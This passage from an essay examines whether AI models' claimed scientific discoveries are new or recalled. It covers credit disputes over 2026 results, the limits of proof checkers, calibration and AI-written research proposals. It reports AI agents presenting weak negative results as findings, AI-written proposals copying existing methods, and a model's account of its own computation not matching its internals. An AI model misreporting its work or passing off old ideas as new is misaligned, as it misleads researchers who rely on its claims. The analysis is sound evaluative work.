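Many earlier papers had assumed the hypothesis to show that other problems were hard. A model that repeated the usual view would have kept that assumption, so this result is further from recall than a proof of something everyone believed. Nobody could have discovered the algorithm's advantage by running it, either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store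 such an input, so the advantage had to be found through a mathematical argument.

A new result may still be built from old parts. Anthropic's paper has 92 references, from a founding paper of the field, published in 1971, to 2026 work on tensors (many-dimensional tables of numbers). Several concern the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system that seems remote from 3-SAT. We can't tell from the list which works Claude used during the search and which it or the researchers added while writing the paper. Two companies' models found similar results in the same month, which also suggests that the necessary parts were already available.

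Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the Computational Complexity blog, distinguishes finding proofs from inventing methods. In his post *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he didn't foresee AI finding proofs so soon. But he still thinks the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, needs "new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own". He wrote this about two weeks before the Riemann proof. It can be hard to tell a new technique from a new use of an old one, since many human techniques also began as adaptations.

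### Disputes over unpublished work

A result can be available to a model even if no journal has published it. In July 2026, Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture was that a map built from polynomials is reversible if its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. Fortune (2026) explains that the new map's determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends three different points to the same place. The example is short, and Monash Lens's *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx* suggests that the difficulty lay in searching an enormous range of possible maps.

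In September, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quoted a mathematician's note about a draft paper that had been on a public link since January 2025 without the mathematician's knowledge. The note says the mathematician understood that the draft "became a feed of the AI models" after 18 months. It also mentions that a student had asked an AI how a paper on the Jacobian result related to the draft. The note doesn't say whether the draft contained the counterexample, or how the mathematician knew that AI models had used it. But it shows how unpublished work could reach a model without the people involved noticing.

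The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result concerns both people and data. The equations describe how fluids flow, and a famous problem is whether their solutions can "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents. OpenAI says the effort began on 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI's proof shows that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

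Smithsonian Magazine notes that two scientists, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, whose employer competes with OpenAI, were already working on the problem. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced its model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger proof, also heavily AI-assisted, that needs no outside force.

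A similar dispute arose over Anthropic, which said in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), he did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*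 (2026).

If both companies' answers are right, neither model recalled the outside researchers' work from its training data. They leave more doubt about whether staff guided the models. OpenAI's staff could have heard about a promising method without seeing the work itself, and Anthropic's staff could have directed the agents to a promising part of the databases without reading anyone's transcripts. In either case, a person would have supplied an important step. Or both discoveries may have been independent, since two groups that study the same equations or search similar DNA data can easily reach the same result.

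The complaint about OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is about credit for earlier research more generally. OpenAI gave a committee of five experts a proof that the pure quantum theory exists in four dimensions. The committee accepted the proof but wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited". The statement includes no reply from OpenAI, though the company had submitted the material to the committee before releasing it, and the committee was reviewing its attribution as well as its correctness.

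Poor citation makes the new part of the proof look larger than it is, and readers can't tell how much the model added until someone traces the construction back to its sources. It doesn't show that the model copied the proof, though, because whether the theory existed was an open question.

### What a proof checker can establish

A proof checker tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. For the Riemann proof, Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran a second, independently written checker. None of the checks found an error.

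The checks would have given the same result if Claude had copied every line from an unpublished manuscript. A checker has no record of published mathematics, so it can't detect that a theorem is old. It also doesn't examine the network that wrote the proof, so its result doesn't show whether a correct proof came from retrieval, a lucky search or a general method.

A formal proof supports the announced result only if the formal theorem means what the announcement claims, and people have to check that. Douglas and colleagues found that the formal statement OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. Szeider checked OpenAI's formal refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that it states the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound than the paper's.

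### Evidence that would show more

With access to the training data, researchers could search for the result and its main ingredients. They would have to look for equivalent statements as well as matching text, because the same theorem can appear in another field under a different name. The search should include user conversations if the company trains on them. Researchers could also use influence functions, or retrain a smaller model without the papers that contain one key ingredient and see whether it can still find the proof.

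Logs of the search would help most with the disputes over guidance. A full log would include the instructions people gave, the documents the agents opened and when the central idea first appeared. In the CRISPR case, it could show whether the agents chose where to look. Anthropic's 14 million tokens on 3-SAT would be especially useful because the company says no person intervened. If the decisive step came straight after the model mentioned a paper with almost the same construction, the step would seem less original. But logs don't record everything a network computes, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds two numbers didn't match what researchers found inside it.

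Researchers also need to know which problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI's release of 6 October covered 372 open problems, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that this was under 10% of those the model had tried. The solved problems may be the ones for which the literature already contained most of what a solution needed. With the full list of attempted problems, mathematicians could rate how close each one was to published work and compare success rates across those ratings, as in a similarity-binned test. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) partly addresses this selection bias by testing models on randomly sampled conjectures instead of celebrated successes.

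Sealed problems combine several of these advantages, if there are many more than ten of them. Contributors would have to keep their solutions off public links and out of AI tools until the test was over. The set could include some problems that need only a small change to a known proof, some that join two distant fields, and some for which the contributors had to invent a method. A model that solved only the first kind would probably be adapting stored proofs. If it also solved many of the problems that had required a new method, it would be much less likely to be just retrieving known techniques.

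## How far should AI scientific advice be trusted?

A benchmark score predicts how well a model will serve a user only if the user's questions resemble the benchmark's. The model in the earlier example gets 90% of near questions and 30% of far ones right, so it scores 78% on a benchmark where 80% of the questions are near. In research, 80% of the questions may be far, in which case the model would get only 42% right (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30%), even though the developer measured the 78% honestly.

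Real models show gaps of this kind. *BOOM* (2025), a benchmark for predicting molecular properties, covers more than 150 combinations of model and task. Even the best model's average error was three times as large on out-of-distribution molecules as on familiar ones. A well-known medical example is the software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the tool looked accurate in the company's internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

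### When a check can replace trust

If a user can easily check an answer, it hardly matters how the model found it. A wrong proof fails in Lean whether the model guessed it or derived it, so the model's accuracy affects only how many attempts the user has to check. At 30% accuracy, a user needs about 3.3 independent attempts on average to get a right answer. That is no trouble if each check takes a minute, but if each takes three months in a laboratory, the average wait is ten months, compared with a little over three at 90% accuracy. When nobody can check the answer, the user has to rely on knowing where the model generalizes.

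A check also establishes only the property it tests. A valid proof may already be known, and a crystal with a low calculated energy may be impossible to make.

Much scientific advice, such as which hypothesis to test or when to abandon a project, is hard to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. They rely on an experiment in which all three took part, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The experiment gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model and extra computing power for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

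The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They had proposed ideas much like those of the original researchers, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented these weak negative results as findings. The AI reviews that the agents obtained along the way would have given a user some warning, since they never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents mostly responded to these reviews by adding caveats.

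Two papers are too few to show how wide the gap is, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on a repeat of one question, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* points out that benchmarks can also understate what a model achieves in use, because they favour tasks with low budgets and short time limits.

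A recalled answer can also be good advice, especially when it comes with a correct source. A chemist who asks for a compound's melting point wants the measured value, and a mathematician who asks about an open problem would be glad to learn that someone solved it in 1985. The source lets them check the answer in minutes. Recall does harm when a model or its developer presents it as a new finding, as with the Erdős problems in October 2025. A model can also do harm by stating a guess as confidently as something it has stored.

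### Do confidence scores fall on unfamiliar questions?

Users could cope with a drop in accuracy if the model's confidence dropped with it. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. A model can easily be calibrated on a benchmark in a way that doesn't help the user. If the model in the example reported 78% confidence in every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated on the benchmark, but in research its confidence would be almost twice its accuracy. A useful confidence score would be about 90% for near questions and about 30% for far ones.

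*Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) examined the confidence of seven drug-binding models on the Runs N' Poses complexes, with 25 predictions for each complex. It focused on ipTM, a model's own estimate of how well it has placed the molecule against the protein. A correct prediction had a higher ipTM than an incorrect one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The prediction with the highest ipTM of the 25 was correct in 60.4% of cases, and one picked at random was correct in 58.6%. The choice usually made no difference, because in about three quarters of cases the 25 predictions were either all right or all wrong.

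How closely the 25 predictions agreed was a better guide. For each predicted pose, the researchers took its distance (RMSD) from the three most similar of the other poses, $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ and $\delta_3$. They counted anything above 2 Å as 2 Å and calculated

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{\min(\delta_m,\ 2\ \text{Å})}{2\ \text{Å}}$$

over all the poses. If every pose had three others within 0.2 Å, the score would be at least 0.9. Correct predictions beat incorrect ones on this score 87% of the time. In the tenth of cases with the most agreement, 96% of the top-ranked predictions were correct, compared with 6% in the tenth with the least. For ipTM, the figures were 92% and 27%.

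Agreement tends to fall as complexes become less similar to the training data, with a rank correlation between 0.45 and 0.67 depending on the model. But agreement predicted success better than similarity did, even though the similarity measure uses the true structure. The top predictions were right in 82% of 205 cases with high agreement and low similarity, but in only 31% of 212 cases with low agreement and high similarity.

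So these models can handle some unfamiliar complexes, and a user can identify many of these. Some of the 205 cases may involve common molecules such as relatives of amino acids, on which co-folding models were already known to do well. The count also includes a complex more than once if several models predicted it.

Broster and colleagues warn that a model can converge on a wrong answer. Recall could easily cause this, because a model that always retrieved the same wrong structure would get a perfect agreement score. Ordinary confidence scores can also be high for wrong answers. For fold-switching proteins, pLDDT can rank wrong structures above right ones. A model can also be highly confident when it places a drug in its original pose, even though researchers have destroyed the binding site.

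Developers can also correct a confidence score after training. In *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026) fitted a curve that converts AlphaFold's ipTM score into the probability that it has placed two proteins against each other accurately enough. On complexes like those used for the fitting, the probabilities closely matched the real success rates. They also applied a curve fitted on one collection of complexes to 304 complexes from another. At two of the three quality levels they tested, the curve did worse than treating the raw score as a probability.

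Refitting the curve to about 30 complexes with known structures from the new collection was enough to beat the raw score at those two levels on one measure of calibration. A second measure improved more slowly. This is encouraging for a laboratory that already has a few dozen results, but less so for someone starting on a new kind of protein, who has none.

Other work finds that confidence can carry over to new data, at least partly. *CalPro* (2026) describes a method for estimating the error in predicted protein structures. After training on structures solved with X-rays, the method held up better than pLDDT on structures solved with electron microscopes. For materials, Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, trained uncertainty estimators on large collections of data and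 tested them on how strongly molecules stick to surfaces. After fine-tuning, the predicted uncertainty correlated positively with the actual error even on the hardest datasets. This correlation helps in deciding which predictions to check first, but it doesn't give the size of the error.

### Recognizing an unfamiliar input

Another safeguard is to flag unfamiliar questions before anyone acts on the answers. The obvious way is to measure how far each question is from the closest training example, but that requires access to the training data and a good measure of similarity. Broster and colleagues suggest that agreement did better than similarity partly because models may learn patterns that the usual similarity measures miss.

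A model's own uncertainty can also serve as a flag. *Multi-domain Distribution Learning for De Novo Drug Design* (2025) presents a program that designs drug molecules and estimates its uncertainty about each atom. The uncertainty was high for designs with bond lengths and angles at the extremes of the training data. Such unusual geometry is fairly easy to detect. But models trained on alcohols and aldehydes failed on a carboxylic acid, which has ordinary bonds, so a flag based on bond lengths would probably have missed this failure.

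Even a good detector may not be enough when most questions are far. Suppose a detector catches 80% of far questions and wrongly flags 10% of near ones. Out of 100 research questions, 20 near and 80 far, it would let through 18 near ones and 16 far ones. The model in the example would get about 21 of those 34 right, or 62%. On the benchmark, with 80 near questions and 20 far, the same detector would raise accuracy to 87%. A developer who reports only the 87% would again mislead the researcher.

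### Old ideas presented as new

Language models now write research proposals as well as answers, and a proposal can look original to someone who doesn't know the literature. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) had 13 experts examine 50 AI-written research documents. Earlier studies had asked experts to rate how novel such documents were, but Gupta and Pruthi told theirs to presume plagiarism and search for the source. The experts judged that 24% of the documents copied an existing method or borrowed heavily from one, and Gupta and Pruthi confirmed these cases with the earlier papers' authors. The figure was 36% with unconfirmed cases included. The published version of the paper adds that another 32% partly overlapped with earlier work.

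One reviewer of the paper objected that telling experts to presume plagiarism could bias them towards finding it. Gupta and Pruthi compared this to searching a program for bugs. People who expect bugs find more of them, and others can then confirm that the bugs are real. This is a good reply for the confirmed cases, but experts who looked equally hard at human papers might have confirmed some plagiarism there too.

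The same reviewer pointed out that the study had no human papers for comparison. In response, Gupta and Pruthi searched the peer reviews of 990 human-written papers from 2016 and 2017 for complaints of plagiarism, and found serious ones for 0.8% to 6.3% of the papers, depending on the conference. This comparison is weak because nobody had told these peer reviewers to look for copied ideas, and Gupta and Pruthi themselves argue that experts miss copying unless told to look for it. The true gap between AI and human papers could be much smaller.

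The 24% is also an uncertain estimate for AI research in general. One system wrote 40 of the 50 documents. Gupta had examined ten published examples before the main study and found heavy overlap in six. If all six kept their scores after the original authors checked them, the rate among the other 40 documents was 15%. That would still be too high to assume that an AI-written proposal is new.

The main system searched for related papers before writing, with explicit instructions not to copy them. The study therefore can't show whether the ideas came from the model's weights or from the papers it retrieved. In either case, a user who wants to know whether an idea is new needs to search the literature.

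Software is a poor substitute for that search. *AgentRxiv* (2025) reports that three plagiarism detectors found nothing in the abstracts of its best AI-written papers, but Gupta and Pruthi found such tools inadequate even for catching plagiarism that the two researchers had deliberately made a model produce. A method described in new words leaves little matching text to find. The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole papers, discards ideas that closely resemble published ones, but in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026), its developers, Lu, Lu and colleagues, still list uncredited use of other people's ideas among the risks.

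### Is a good record enough?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defends a similar attitude to algorithms. On this view, called computational reliabilism, a reliable algorithm justifies belief in its output even if nobody can explain how it works inside. Evidence of reliability can include measured accuracy, formal methods and the competence of the experts involved. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) calls transparency redundant because its approach aims to manage the risks of machine learning without making the systems transparent.

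The opposing view is that a track record covers only the kinds of case in it. To trust a model on other kinds, we need a reason to expect that what worked before will keep working, and a known mechanism can provide one. For example, a drug trial in adults doesn't establish a safe dose for newborns, but a doctor who knows that the liver breaks the drug down, and that a newborn's liver does this slowly, at least knows to give less.

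Reliabilists can accept part of this. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls a process reliable if it usually gives adequate results in the kinds of cases where people use it. By that standard, success on near questions does not justify trust on far ones. Deciding which kinds of cases to count is harder. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises this problem for doctors who disagree with an AI system. They could compare their reliability with the system's across the whole population, in the local community or among patients with one disease, and computational reliabilism doesn't settle which comparison to use. The model in the example is 90%, 78%, 42% or 30% reliable, depending on the group of questions. A sensible rule is to use the narrowest group that matches the new question and still contains enough tested cases.

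A known mechanism would help most where a model has no record on similar questions. Because researchers know how the small addition network works, they can trust it on sums that nobody has tried, and they know it will fail on sums modulo 11. Nobody understands AlphaFold or a large language model as completely. Users can't yet tell which predictions will be wrong from partial accounts, such as the finding that charge affects predicted hairpins. For now, a record on similar questions is the better reason to trust a scientific model. On questions unlike any in the record, users should treat its answers as suggestions to test.

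### What to ask a developer

1. What did the model train on, including any earlier general training and any artificial data, and can users search it for their own case?
2. How accurate is the model at each distance from that data? The answer should give the measure of distance, the number of test questions in each group and the score of a method that simply copies the nearest case.
3. Has anyone tested it on data from other laboratories, entirely outside the training database? *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry* (2026) treats this as a stricter test than a split by date.
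4. When the model reports 90% confidence on far questions, how often is it right? If the developer corrected the confidence scores, users should ask which data the correction came from and how many results of their own they would need to redo it.
5. What happens when the question has no good answer, such as where a drug sits in a pocket that can't hold it? A model that always returns a confident structure needs some other warning.
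6. If the developer says that a result is new, who searched for earlier versions of it, and did they look for the same idea in different words?
7. How many attempts failed, and how much did people guide the ones that succeeded?
8. Do all these answers apply to the current version? An update can change a model's accuracy on some kinds of question while its overall score stays the same.
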